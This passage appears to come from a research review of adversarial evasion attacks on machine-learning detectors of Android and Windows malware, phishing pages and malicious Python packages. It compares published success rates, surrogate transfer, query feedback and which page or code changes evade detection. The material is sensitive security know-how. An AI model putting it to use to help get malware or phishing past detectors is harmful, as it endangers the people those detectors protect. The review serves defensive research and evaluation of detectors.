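*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) measures this kind of disagreement with the models' gradients. A gradient lists how quickly a model's loss, a measure of its error, changes as each feature changes. The alignment of two models is the cosine of the angle between their gradients, g for the target and ĝ for the surrogate:

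alignment = (g · ĝ) / (|g| × |ĝ|)

Gradient alignment is 1 if the two models' gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a linear model the gradient is proportional to the weights, so the two models in the example have an alignment of about 0.43. The experiments used Drebin with 5,000 features and trained surrogates and targets on separate apps. Better-aligned models led to more similar attacks. Attacks built on simpler surrogates also transferred better on average, because the gradients of simpler models depend less on which apps are in the training set. Complex surrogates tended to have weaknesses that other models did not share.

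Earlier in 2018, Suciu and colleagues found a large gap between an attack's success rates against the attacker's own model and the real one, using images of handwritten digits. They hid the outer pixels from the attacker, who trained and tested his attack on cropped images. In two versions of the experiment, 67% and 86% of the images fooled his own model, but only 3% and 7% fooled the real one. Their malware experiments tested poisoning rather than evasion, so this result is evidence about missing features in general, not about malware.

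### Shared features and no feedback

The 2021 study by Boutsikas and colleagues is a strict test of transfer because the attacker shares the target's features and preprocessing but never sees its output. The surrogate was a single decision tree, and the target was a neural network with seven hidden layers. Both were good detectors, with F1 scores of 0.916 and 0.934 respectively on files they had not trained on. The attack used Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that estimates the value of a move by simulating random continuations. Each move was a simulated edit to a file's recorded properties, and the search succeeded when the surrogate labelled the file benign. The longest successful sequence had five edits.

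The attack succeeded on the surrogate for 52% of the malware according to the paper's introduction, and for more than 56% according to its results. About 8.8% then evaded the target, compared with 5.3% for random edits. In some parts of the paper, these last two percentages are shares of the altered files that had evaded the surrogate, but in a figure they are shares of all the malware. Either way, more than four fifths of the files that evaded the surrogate failed to evade the target.

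The comparison with random edits depends on what the percentages are shares of. If they are shares of the files that evaded the surrogate, the guided search transferred better, at 8.8% against 5.3%. If they are shares of all the malware, the guided search found more files that evaded the surrogate than random edits did, since random edits fooled it with less than 23% of the malware. But only about 17% of the guided search's files also evaded the target, compared with about 23% for random edits.

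The surrogate's structure helps explain the poor transfer. Changing one yes-or-no property was enough for 71% of the files that evaded the surrogate. A decision tree checks only a few features for each decision, so one change can send a file down a different branch. The same change may hardly affect the score of a neural network, which combines thousands of inputs.

Even the 8.8% may overstate the attack's effect, because the target may already have missed some of these files before the edits. Boutsikas and colleagues do not report how many. If the target's errors were evenly split between the two classes, an F1 of 0.934 would mean that it missed about 6.6% of malware without the attack.

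### What later experiments confirm and revise

Two studies from August 2026 found much better transfer. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, the attacker knows all the features and a tenth of the target's training data, computes a single change on a surrogate, and applies it to every malicious file. On Windows malware, 77.7% of files evaded the target when each of the 17 changeable features could rise by up to a quarter of its range, and 97.6% did when each could rise by up to half. On Android malware, 72.1% of files evaded the target with up to 50 changes, and 98.3% with up to 200. Surrogates of a different design worked almost as well.

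These results confirm Huang and colleagues' finding that an attacker with the exact features can do well without the model. They are consistent with the 2021 result, because Boutsikas and colleagues' search favoured the shortest sequence of edits that fooled the surrogate, with no sequence longer than five edits, while these attackers could change many features by large amounts. But when the defender added a drift detector, which flags unusual files for a person to inspect, the largest changes sometimes succeeded less often than moderate ones.

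McFadden and colleagues directly varied how much the attacker knew about the features. They used seven Android classifiers and three feature sets, with 379, 10,000 and 11,912 features. In one set of tests, they altered malware until it evaded a surrogate, then gave the files unchanged to the target. The surrogate and target were always trained on different apps. The test included only malware that every classifier detected before the attack, so earlier misses do not inflate the evasion rates.

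| Further difference between surrogate and target | Altered malware that evades the target |
|---|---|
| None | 59.4% |
| Year of the training data | 59.4% |
| Classifier | 44.7% |
| Feature set | 42.5% |
| All three | 41.3% |

The attacker lost 17 percentage points by using the wrong feature set and 15 by using the wrong classifier. The confidence intervals for those two results overlap, so knowing the features was not clearly more valuable than knowing the classifier in these tests. The 2019 study gave a different impression, because its attacker was handicapped mainly by poor knowledge of the features. But the two studies test different mistakes. All three Android feature sets use yes-or-no features and share many items, so the attacker was wrong only about some of the items. Huang and colleagues' attacker knew the items but encoded them incorrectly, and the newer results give no evidence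 that this mistake is harmless.

Results also varied widely between targets, which the averages don't show. When classifier, features and training year all differed, only 4.2% of the altered files evaded a detector trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its decisions. An attacker who can see the target's labels and keep adjusting the files does considerably better.

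Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, tested whether a more thorough attack on the surrogate transfers better. They used 30 features from EMBER, with a neural network as the surrogate and a random forest as the target. The surrogate learned from the target's labels, so the attacker sees some of the target's output. A one-step attack beat a ten-step attack on the target at all eight strengths tested. Its highest success rate was 52.9%, compared with 45.2% for the ten-step attack. The researchers suggest that the longer attack fits the surrogate too closely.

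The published numbers do not support that explanation. Alevcan and colleagues divide the success rate on the target by the success rate on the surrogate to get a transfer score, which ranges from 0.24 to 0.80. Dividing the target success rates by these scores gives a surrogate success rate of about 66% for both attacks at every strength, although the text describes it as rising with strength. If 66% is correct, the ten-step attack was no better than the other attack on the surrogate, and the transfer score is just the target success rate divided by a constant. The success rates also include files that the models misclassified without any attack, about 12% for the target and 26% for the surrogate.

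### Binary malware features and mixed phishing features

With yes-or-no features, the strength of an attack is the number of features changed. With counts, lengths and ages, the size of each change also matters, which is why Huang and colleagues needed θ as well as γ. The phishing datasets contain both kinds of feature, so an attacker may know that a detector measures the length of an address but not how much shorter the address has to be.

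The number of features also makes percentages hard to compare. In the 2017 Android study, an attacker with perfect knowledge reduced the standard detector's detections by about a third by changing two of the 10,000 features, or 0.02%. On LNU-Phish, changing 10% of the 27 features at random, or about three, had an average impact of 5%. The Android attacker did more damage because he knew which two features to change. Huang and colleagues likewise found that adding chosen calls lowered recall, whereas adding random ones did not. The percentage of features an attacker knows or changes is therefore of little use for judging the danger without the number of features and the way he chooses them.

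Robustness can also depend on the type of feature. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* reports that random forests were much harder to evade on Drebin than on images of digits. An attack on Drebin changed at most 30 of 5,000 features, so it was unlikely to affect every tree. An attack on an image changed almost every pixel slightly, which was often enough to change a tree's decision because trees place their thresholds close to values in the training data. In one tree, the threshold for a pixel's brightness was 0.002, so raising the brightness from 0 to 0.028 reversed the decision.

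Phishing features are probably more like the images than the Android apps in this respect. There are only 27 to 48 of them, so each is likely to appear in many trees, and some are numeric, so a small change can move them across a threshold. The random forest's resistance on Drebin is therefore a poor reason to expect the same from a phishing detector.

### What an altered vector leaves unproved

These recall figures do not show that any working program evaded detection. Demontis and colleagues treat adding features as generally safe but warn that inserting many may not always be feasible. Any inserted code that runs has to work with the rest of the program, and a single mistake can make Android refuse to run the app.

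In the API-call study, the change computed using the surrogate is an increase in a scaled number, which a programmer has to turn into a whole number of calls with valid arguments. Huang and colleagues tried this with one program. When a security researcher added a single call to its source code, the detector's confidence that the program was malicious fell from 98.43% to 88.88%. Adding the call eight times reduced it to zero. A change computed using a surrogate can therefore carry over to a real program, but Huang and colleagues tried only one, whose source code was available, and they report no test of whether it still did its malicious work.

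Boutsikas and colleagues edited only the recorded properties in EMBER, which does not include the programs themselves. They assume the altered malware would still work, which they call a strong assumption, and leave testing it to future research. McFadden and colleagues reduce the problem by limiting the attacker to code fragments from real apps, each with a known effect on the features. Every altered vector should then correspond to an app that someone could build. But they calculated their success rates from the vectors, so the rates are valid only if the fragments work together and leave the malware's behaviour unchanged.

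## Experiments on working files and web pages

Researchers need to test similar detectors on both feature vectors and working objects to measure how much of an attack's effect survives in a real file or page. They have done both for phishing pages, and on average most of the effect disappeared in working pages, although a single change to the page made some detectors lose nearly all their ability to detect phishing. For malicious software packages, the main results come only from working code and are much worse for the defender.

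### Checking that an altered object still works

The easiest way to keep an altered object working is to allow only changes that should not affect how it works. Gressel and colleagues added material to phishing pages but removed nothing, because removing something might break the page. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, altered malicious Python packages using only rewrites that preserve what the code does. They checked the rewrites on some real malicious packages and with unit tests, which compare the result of a small piece of code with the expected one. Restricting the changes in this way covers every altered object, but objects can still break if the reasoning about which changes are safe is wrong. A unit test usually covers one change at a time, whereas an altered package may combine several. A program that inspects its own code can also break after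 a change that would be harmless in other programs.

Researchers can check an altered web page by comparing how it and the original look in a browser. Gressel and colleagues opened 100 of their 10,000 altered pages by hand, and all 100 loaded and looked the same as the originals. If those 100 were a random sample, probably fewer than 300 of the 10,000 pages are faulty. In *Multi-SpacePhish*, Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti describe a 2022 contest whose rules required every altered page to render exactly like the original.

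A matching picture does not prove that the login form still sends the password to the phisher. Checking this requires filling in the form, and a stored copy of an old phishing page may have no working server to receive the password. The comparison can also be too strict. Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti note that victims are often distracted, so a page that looks slightly different may still deceive them.

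A program's malicious work is usually invisible, so researchers check whether an altered version still does it by running both versions in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records which files a program changes and which connections it opens. They then compare the two records. The original must show malicious behaviour in the sandbox, because if it does nothing, a broken copy will produce the same record. Malware is often inactive in a sandbox. It may detect the isolation, wait for a command, or depend on a server that no longer exists. Even when the records match, the comparison covers only what the programs did during the run.

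### The Feature Importance Guided Attack

Gressel and colleagues tested their Feature Importance Guided Attack (FIGA) first on feature vectors and then on working pages. The attacker, who knows the 52 features and their averages but not the learning algorithm, controls the page's code and address. He ranks the features by importance and moves the top ones towards values typical of legitimate pages. Three parameters define the attack family:

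- n, the number of features changed, from 1 to 52;
- ε, the total size of the change relative to the page's own feature values;
- f, the ranking method, one of five standard measures of importance.

To define ε, Gressel and colleagues rescale every feature to between 0 and 1. If S is the sum of a page's rescaled values, then:

change per feature = ε × S / n

A feature stops changing once it reaches 0 or 1. For a page with S = 6, an ε of 0.5 allows a total change of 3, which is 0.3 each for ten features or 0.1 each for thirty. Raising n, the number of features changed, therefore makes each change smaller, which may be why no single n suited every detector. Success generally rose with ε, and the ranking method had the least effect on it.

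The success rate in this study is the relative drop in recall, which is the same as impact. Gressel and colleagues searched up to 13,000 combinations of the three parameters for each detector on their main dataset and reported the best one. Logistic regression lost all its detections at an ε of 0.25, whereas the three tree-based detectors needed an ε of 4, the largest value in the search. An ε of 4 permits a change of four times the sum of the page's feature values.

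This search requires the detector's outputs, so an attacker without feedback could not run it. The published maxima therefore overstate what such an attacker would achieve by choosing the parameters in advance. In the abstract, Gressel and colleagues report an average success rate of 94% across four phishing datasets and one set of census records. The best results in the paper's tables average about 99.5%, and they do not explain how they calculated the lower figure. At either rate, the attack removes nearly all detections on feature vectors.

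### What remained on real pages

Gressel and colleagues built their altered pages from the main dataset, the only one that includes the pages' source code. They left each page's address unchanged and only added to its code. This restriction and the need for repeatable changes reduced the 52 features to eight. They dropped one promising feature because attacking it would have produced gigabyte-sized pages. After building the pages, they ran the feature extractor again, so the results include side effects of the changes.

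| Detector | Recall, feature vectors | Impact | Recall, real pages | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.6% → 0% | 100% | 87.4% → 86.2% | 1.4% |
| XGBoost | 97.0% → 0.4% | 99.5% | 98.6% → 90.2% | 8.5% |
| Random forest | 97.5% → 3.7% | 96.2% | 97.7% → 87.2% | 10.7% |
| Multilayer perceptron (a neural network) | 96.6% → 0% | 100% | 97.7% → 85.3% | 12.7% |
| FastAI neural network | 91.7% → 0% | 100% | 94.5% → 74.6% | 21.1% |
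| Decision tree | 96.1% → 1.3% | 98.7% | 94.7% → 72.0% | 24.0% |

The six impacts on real pages average 13.05%, as correctly reported in the abstract. The 52% given in the introduction for the 10,000 real pages cannot be an average over these detectors, because the most affected one lost only 24% of its detections.

An impact of 13% means that average recall fell from about 95% to 83%, so the share of phishing pages that went undetected rose from about 5% to 17%. Gressel and colleagues reasonably argue that even this increase would appeal to people who build phishing sites in bulk.

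The ranking of the detectors by robustness also changed. Logistic regression was the easiest to defeat on feature vectors, where the attack needed only six features and a small ε, but it was almost unaffected on real pages. It may have relied on features of the address, which the page attack did not change. The decision tree lost the most detections on real pages, although on vectors the attack needed an ε above 3 to remove 90% of its detections. A defender who chose a detector for its resistance to small changes in feature space could therefore have picked the one that did worst of the six on real pages.

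The page attack could change fewer features, could only increase them, and had side effects, but the experiment does not show how much each contributed to the fall from 99% to 13%. Gressel and colleagues mainly blame the restrictions on features. They searched for the best parameters on vectors using just the eight permitted features, but they do not report the success rate from that search. The restrictions explain the gap if that rate was also near 13%, but side effects do if it was much higher.

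The restrictions were also stricter than those a phisher would follow. Gressel and colleagues expect a determined attacker to change the address and remove parts of the page, and they avoided both only to be sure that automatically altered pages would work. These restrictions make their 13% lower than a skilled attacker might achieve, but they again chose n and ε separately for each detector, which raises the figure.

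### Where a change enters the detector

*SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) compares real and simulated changes on a larger set of detectors. It classifies attacks by the stage of the detector at which the attacker introduces the change and by the access this requires. Apruzzese also co-wrote the earlier phishing experiments on feature vectors.

| Where the change enters | Access the attacker needs | Limits on the change |
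|---|---|---|
| Web page or address | His own page | The page has to work, and the extractor may not register the change |
| Preprocessing | Write access inside the detector | The feature values must describe a possible page |
| Model input | Write access deeper inside the detector | None; the vector need not match any page |

Most feature-space experiments correspond to the last two rows. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that such experiments are realistic if the attacker can write to the detector's internal data. He then doesn't have to find a page that matches his vector, so the inverse feature-mapping problem does not arise. The argument is valid, but it relies on a different attacker from the one in the original experiments. Someone who can overwrite a model's input can probably overwrite its label too, and then has little need for an evasion attack. Apruzzese and colleagues also consider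 this kind of access very unlikely in phishing.

They trained 18 detectors, one for each combination of three algorithms (logistic regression, a random forest and a convolutional neural network), three feature sets and two datasets. The feature sets covered the address and its domain (35 features), the page's code (22 features), or both. The datasets were DeltaPhish and a sample of 4,000 pages from a larger collection called Zenodo. They repeated the experiment 50 times with different random splits of the data. For each dataset, they attacked with 100 phishing pages that the best detector had flagged in one of the runs.

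Their realistic attacker is a gray-box one who has correctly guessed two of the 57 features (3.5%), one from the page's address and one from its code. He does not know how the extractor calculates them and never sees the detector's output. A better-informed attacker also knows the calculation. The attackers with write access alter many features at once, but they never see the detector's output either.

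The table gives recall for the detectors that use all 57 features when the attacker targets both the address and the code.

| Dataset and classifier | No attack | Realistic page changes | Better-informed page changes | Preprocessing | Model input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaPhish, logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| DeltaPhish, random forest | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
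| DeltaPhish, neural network | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Zenodo, logistic regression | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Zenodo, random forest | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Zenodo, neural network | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.15 |

Changes at the model input had an average impact of 96%, compared with 27% for the realistic page changes. As with FIGA, this gap is partly because the attacker with access to the model input directly changed dozens of features.

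Knowing more about the extractor did not help the attacker much. The better-informed page changes had an average impact of 21%, less than the simpler ones. Against the random forest on DeltaPhish, recall was 0.92 after the better-informed changes and 0.77 after the simpler ones. Without feedback, the attacker could not tell whether even a more precise change would work. Some changes made phishing pages easier to detect. On DeltaPhish, a random forest that used only the address features caught 56% of the original pages and 84% of the altered ones.

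The preprocessing attacks also test how well experts can predict the side effects of changing a page. Apruzzese and colleagues had written the extractor themselves, and they set the features to values they expected a page change to produce. For the random forest on Zenodo, these values cut recall to 0.21, but the better-informed changes to real pages left it at 0.94. For the neural network on the same data, the simulated attack raised recall to 0.99, while the real changes lowered it to 0.83. Some of the difference is deliberate, because an attacker with write access would want a stronger effect than a page change produces, but for the neural network the simulated attack was weaker than the real one.

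The results for the random forest on DeltaPhish were close, at 0.86 and 0.92. Apruzzese and colleagues take such cases as evidence that well-chosen changes to features can have the same effect as changes to a page. That is true of this detector, but the Zenodo results do not show how a researcher could recognise such cases without building the pages.

Their page experiments also leave some doubt about whether the modified pages would still work. To attack the address, they replaced it with a random string in a plausible format, which did not lead to a working page. One of their changes to the code would alter the look of some links unless the attacker also adjusted the page's styling. They skipped this adjustment because their extractor does not measure styling. That is reasonable for measuring recall, but it means the tested pages were not quite the ones a phisher would use.

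### The 3 to 10% loss and the "immune" detectors

Some detectors in *SpacePhish* lost far more to realistic attacks than the 3 to 10% given in its abstract, which also says that some detectors are immune. Apruzzese and colleagues report losses of 10% on DeltaPhish and 3% on Zenodo for random forests that use only the page's code, but logistic regression with all 57 features lost 58% of its detections on DeltaPhish and 67% on Zenodo.

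The claim of immunity relies on a p-value of 0.22 for one detector, the random forest on Zenodo with all the features. Apruzzese and colleagues compared averages over the 50 repetitions using Welch's t-test, which allows for different amounts of variation. They concluded that the attack affected the neural network (p = 0.002) but not the random forest. Yet average recall fell from 0.97 to 0.94 for both detectors. The p-values differ because the random forest's results varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.171 compared with 0.063 for the neural network.

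| Detector on Zenodo | Recall before | Recall under attack | Standard deviation under attack | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.171 | 0.22 |
| Neural network | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.063 | 0.002 |

For the random forest, a 95% confidence interval for the average change runs from a gain of about two percentage points to a loss of about eight. This range is compatible with no effect, but also with a larger loss than the neural network's. Recall cannot exceed 1, so an average of 0.94 with a standard deviation of 0.171 is possible only if at least one of the 50 trained versions caught fewer than half of the altered pages, and a defender who deployed that version would not be immune to the attack.

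### Choosing the change, and combining changes

*Multi-SpacePhish*, the journal extension from June 2024, tests many more changes on the same datasets. Yuan and colleagues tried 24 changes to the page's code, which they classed as invisible, subtle or obvious. They also combined changes at different stages of the detector. According to the abstract, combining changes to the page with changes inside the detector can reduce recall from 0.95 to 0. This result is for DeltaPhish and a random forest that uses only the page's code.

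The combination was unnecessary, because one invisible change to the page had already reduced the same detector's recall from 0.947 to 0. The same change reduced the recall of the random forest that used all 57 features from 0.945 to 0.037. An ordinary phisher could make this change without access to the detector. The extension therefore weakens the main conclusion of *SpacePhish*, that realistic attacks are much less disruptive than earlier studies suggested. The earlier page changes had mild effects because the experimenters had picked weak ones, and the need to build a real page gave those detectors little protection.

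An attacker would still have to know which change to make. Yuan and colleagues plotted only the strongest change in each group, which they identified from the results. Other changes had no effect or improved detection. On Zenodo, one pair of page changes reduced the recall of all three code-based detectors to zero, while another pair had no effect. On DeltaPhish, some pairs raised the neural network's recall from 0.79 to 1. An attacker who picked one of the 24 changes at random, without feedback, would do worse than the published maximum, perhaps much worse.

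In the 2022 contest, the effect of a change also depended on the detector. The organisers provided ten phishing pages and eight detectors that analysed only the pages' code. The realistic change from *SpacePhish* lowered the detectors' confidence that the pages were phishing by 3.4% on average, and most pages whose scores fell still scored above 0.5. In a later test, the strongest invisible change lowered the average confidence of two detectors from about 0.9 to 0.02 and that of two others to about 0.5. The average confidence of the remaining four rose very slightly.

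The invisible changes were also more effective than the visible ones on DeltaPhish and Zenodo. On DeltaPhish, invisible changes reduced the recall of a code-based logistic regression from 0.78 to 0.47, while visible ones had little effect on any detector. The need to deceive human visitors did not limit the phisher here, because these detectors examine the page's code, while visitors see only the rendered page.

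### Malicious Python packages

Montaruli and colleagues studied packages on PyPI, the public repository from which Python programmers download shared code. An attacker uploads a package that looks useful but steals data or opens a connection to the attacker's machine. Python packages usually include their source code, so the attacker can rewrite any part of it and has much more freedom than someone who has only a compiled Windows program.

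The experiment used 3,190 malicious and 3,368 benign packages. Montaruli and colleagues trained three tree-based classifiers on features such as counts of sensitive function calls and measures of how random a package's text looks. They also tested GuardDog, which uses fixed rules. They altered only the malicious packages and measured recall at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Detector | Recall before | Recall under attack | Impact |
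|---|---|---|---|
| GuardDog | 6.63% | 1.00% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 69.14% | 4.60% | 93% |
| Random forest | 90.54% | 12.10% | 87% |
| XGBoost | 95.27% | 24.30% | 74% |

XGBoost was the best detector both before and under attack, but the number of malicious packages it caught fell from about 3,040 to about 775. Montaruli and colleagues had included features that count signs of disguised code, but these did not prevent the loss in a model that had not trained on altered packages. Training on such packages restored most of the recall.

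The attack's impact on GuardDog was 85%, close to its impact on the random forest, but GuardDog had caught fewer than 7% of the packages before the attack altered them. At this false-positive rate, the attack made almost no practical difference to a defender relying on GuardDog.

The attack on these packages repeatedly adjusted each package to lower the score that the detector returned, so it was not a gray-box attack in the sense used for FIGA and *SpacePhish*. This feedback probably explains much of the difference from the 13% and 27% average impacts on phishing pages. The freedom to rewrite source code must have helped too, but the experiment does not separate the two effects. The results are still strong evidence that functional constraints do not reliably protect a detector. An attacker with feedback and full control of the source code can satisfy the constraints and still remove about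 three quarters of the best detector's detections.

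## Comparing attack families on equal terms

The attack on Python packages cut the best detector's detections by about three quarters, and realistic changes to phishing pages cut detections by about a quarter on average. These figures don't show which attack is stronger, because the experiments differed in the detectors they used, the changes they allowed and the feedback attackers received. Even attacks on one kind of file are difficult to compare.

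### Why two success rates may not be comparable

*Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) cites several earlier attacks on Windows malware detectors. A gradient-based attack had a 60% evasion rate against MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. A reinforcement-learning attack had a rate of only 13.32% against MalConv, but 68.64% against boosted decision trees. Another attack evaded 12 of the 70 detectors on VirusTotal, a result that can't be converted into the share of files that evaded detection.

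A success rate describes one attack against one detector, so it is not enough to judge either on its own. Li, Akil and Bertino tested MalGuise, a published attack that alters Windows programs, on malware from their study of drift-adaptive detectors. Over 90% of the files evaded MalConv, but only about 13% evaded their own undefended detector.

Researchers also count different outcomes as success. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which only have to stop the detector from labelling a file as malware, from targeted ones, which have to make the file look like a particular kind of benign software. An altered file may also follow the rules of its format but fail to run, or run without doing its malicious work. A stricter definition can only lower an attack's success rate.

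Two attacks on the same detector may not start from the same files. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, the malware generator Pesidious used its own classifier to select which files to alter. That classifier flagged many more of the source files than the EMBER detector did, so Pesidious tried to alter more files. If a researcher then measured Pesidious's success against EMBER, the total would include files that EMBER had missed before they were altered.

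### The parameters of an attack family

Most of the experiments so far vary one or two parameters and fix the rest. The table lists the main ones.

| Parameter | Example | What the number leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of features known | Apruzzese and Subrahmanian: 10% to 70% | Which features they are, and whether the attacker can change them |
| Number of changes | Demontis and colleagues: features changed per app | How hard each change is |
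| Size of changes | Huang and colleagues: amount added to each feature | Whether a real file can have the new value |
| Cost budget | Allagan and colleagues: total cost of up to 18 | Whether the assigned costs match real effort |
| Query budget | McFadden and colleagues: 20 per app | Whether the attacker sees a score or only a label |
| Feature space or problem space | Apruzzese and colleagues: page, preprocessing or model input | Whether the altered object still works |

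Nobody can say in general how much of one parameter makes up for a lack of another, such as how many extra queries make up for not knowing a tenth of the features. Two attack families are therefore directly comparable only along a parameter that both vary, with the others held equal.

McFadden and colleagues distinguish between an attack's set of permitted edits and its strategy for choosing among them, which the table does not do. Researchers often propose both at once, so a high success rate may come from a better strategy or just from more powerful edits.

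### How the ranking depends on strength

Suppose two attack families target the same detector, which has a recall of 0.90 before the attack. The recall values in this example are invented. The attacker in family A knows a few important features and soon runs out of useful changes. The attacker in family B knows all the features but not which ones matter, so he progresses more slowly but can keep going for longer.

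| Features changed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall under family A | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Recall under family B | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

With five changes, family A has an impact of 0.50 and family B has 0.33. With ten changes, the figures are 0.52 and 0.60. If recall falls in a straight line between the tested points, the curves cross between eight and nine changes. A researcher who tested only five or only ten changes would rank the families correctly for that number of changes, but the ranking would be reversed at the other.

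The ranking also depends on what the horizontal axis measures. Suppose each change in family A takes four units of effort, because it involves the domain's infrastructure, and each change in family B takes one. With 4 units, A can make one change, which leaves recall at 0.72, and B can make four, which leaves it at about 0.67. With 20 units, A can make five changes and B twenty, which leaves recall at 0.45 and 0.18 respectively. Family B is now ahead at both levels of effort, although the detector and the effect of each change are the same as before.

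The choice of attack strength can matter even when the curves don't cross. *Tarallo* (Digregorio et al., 2025) compares three attacks on a detector that analyses the sequence of API calls a program makes. All three add calls to the recorded sequence, up to a limit on the resulting overhead. The table gives their effectiveness scores on one of two datasets, as percentages.

| Attack | 20% overhead | 50% overhead | 70% overhead |
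|---|---|---|---|
| The new attack in *Tarallo* | 97.4% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| An earlier attack | 64.9% | 85.6% | 92.6% |
| Random additions | 26.7% | 36.7% | 70.2% |

The attacks rank in the same order throughout, but the new attack's lead over the earlier one shrinks from 32 percentage points to 6. Without a strict limit, both almost always succeed. Even random additions do well at 70% overhead, so a high success rate at that limit is weak evidence that a method is good.

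### A comparison by design

Pierazzi and colleagues compare nine attacks in the work they later extended into a 2025 journal article. Six are from other fields: images, face recognition, text, PDF files, JavaScript and the attribution of source code to its author. The other three are attacks on Android malware detectors, two from earlier papers and one of their own. They describe each attack by the four conditions from their formal analysis: transformations, semantics, plausibility and robustness to preprocessing.

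The comparison lists weaknesses and does not rank the attacks by success rate. One of the earlier Android attacks leaves traces that a defender could easily find without machine learning, and it relies on calls that do nothing, which an analysis of the running program could remove. The paper on the other attack does not state which preprocessing the changes survive. That attack may also alter what the app does, which Pierazzi and colleagues suggest is one reason so many of its altered apps failed. They designed their own attack to avoid these faults and tested it with full knowledge of the model. On a dataset of about 150,000 apps, it evaded both Drebin and the version with evenly spread weights. The journal article also examines training on altered apps as a defence.

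Comparing attacks by their design can reveal faults that success rates don't show. For example, an attack that leaves obvious traces may still evade every detector in an experiment if none of them checks for those traces. But the comparison can't show how much each fault matters in practice, and the researchers who chose the criteria also built the attack that meets them.

Pierazzi and colleagues also explain why an attack's margin of success matters. Some attacks stop as soon as the score falls below the threshold, while others push it as low as the constraints allow. If an attack has found the lowest score in feature space, the side effects of building the real object cannot lower it further. If the attack stopped early, they could raise or lower the score. Two attacks with the same success rate on feature vectors may therefore succeed at different rates on working files. Bostani, Cortellazzi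 and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, complain that research on defences is fragmented because studies examine variables such as this margin and the realism of the altered files separately.

### REPLICANT against earlier attacks

In August 2026, McFadden and colleagues compared REPLICANT with earlier attacks under nearly equal conditions. Each attacker had a surrogate, could submit each app up to 20 times, and saw only the label. All but one of the attacks chose from the same set of edits. The surrogate and the target could each use any of seven classifiers, three feature sets and two training periods, which gave 1,764 possible pairings. The researchers repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

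| Attack | Same classifier, features and training period | All combinations |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 78.8% |
| MEME (adapted from Windows malware) | 89.8% | 73.2% |
| APG (by Pierazzi and colleagues) | 77.7% | 65.2% |
| AdvDroidZero | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| EvadeDroid | 69.7% | 56.6% |
| Random choices | 62.6% | 59.4% |

REPLICANT's mean success rate of 78.8% is 13.6 percentage points higher than APG's and 22.2 points higher than EvadeDroid's, which are relative gains of 20.9% and 39.2%. The range of 20.9% to 39.2% that McFadden and colleagues give covers only earlier Android attacks. The relative gain over MEME, the strongest of five Windows methods they adapted, is about 8%.

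An attacker who picked edits and submission times at random succeeded 59.4% of the time, more often than EvadeDroid. Much of every attack's success in this experiment therefore came from the shared edits and the 20 attempts. AdvDroidZero and EvadeDroid were at a disadvantage because they were designed to use the target's confidence scores. Here they had to use the surrogate's scores, so the table doesn't show how well they work under their original assumptions.

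AdvDroidZero was the only attack not given the full shared set of edits, because it did worse with them. McFadden and colleagues measured the effect in a smaller test with one feature set and matching classifiers. With the reduced set of edits, AdvDroidZero succeeded 51.8% of the time and REPLICANT 76.6%. With the full set, AdvDroidZero succeeded 34.7% of the time and REPLICANT 95.5%. REPLICANT's lead grew from 25 points with the reduced set to 61 with the full set, so giving both attacks identical edits does not settle how much better REPLICANT is.

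The ranking also depends on which surrogates the comparison includes. EvadeDroid beat AdvDroidZero by eight points when the surrogate matched the target, but lost by five over all combinations. The surrogate matches the target in only 42 of the 1,764 combinations, and the overall mean counts every combination equally. Real attackers may not be spread evenly across these combinations, so the 78.8% mean does not estimate how often a typical attacker would succeed.

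Other choices in the test setup changed the success rates just as much. The main dataset counts an app as malicious if at least two VirusTotal products flag it. When the researchers raised this threshold to four, REPLICANT's rate rose from 78.8% to 94.1% and APG's from 65.2% to 83.8%. On malware from the target's training year, REPLICANT succeeded 70.0% of the time and APG 53.4%. On malware from three years later, the rates were 95.4% and 91.9%. REPLICANT's relative gain over APG was therefore 31% on the older malware and 4% on the newer malware.

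### What the results imply about feature knowledge

REPLICANT's attacker never learns which features the target uses, but in some combinations of surrogate and target, the surrogate happens to use the same ones. The table shows the attacker's success rate with up to 20 queries, and how much higher it is than when the attacker prepares each app on the surrogate and submits it without further changes.

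| Surrogate compared with target | Success with up to 20 queries | Gain from queries, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same classifier and features | 96.6% | 37 |
| Different classifier | 87.4% | 43 |
| Different features | 78.8% | 36 |
| Different classifier, features and training period | 73.0% | 32 |

An attacker with the wrong features and 20 queries succeeded 78.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for one with the right features and classifier but no feedback. Feedback, even labels alone, helped more here than a matching surrogate, and the attacker needed only about three queries on average to do better than the apps prepared in advance. Keeping the features secret would be weak protection against an attacker who can test files this often.

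The right features still raised the success rate, by 18 points when the classifiers matched and by 14 when they did not. The last row also changes the training period, but that made no difference on its own. Without feedback, the right features added only about three points when the classifiers differed, so feature knowledge seems more valuable to an attacker who can also query the target. McFadden and colleagues offer a partial explanation. A target with a smaller feature set does not register many of the edits an attacker has learned to make, so queries can't help with those edits.

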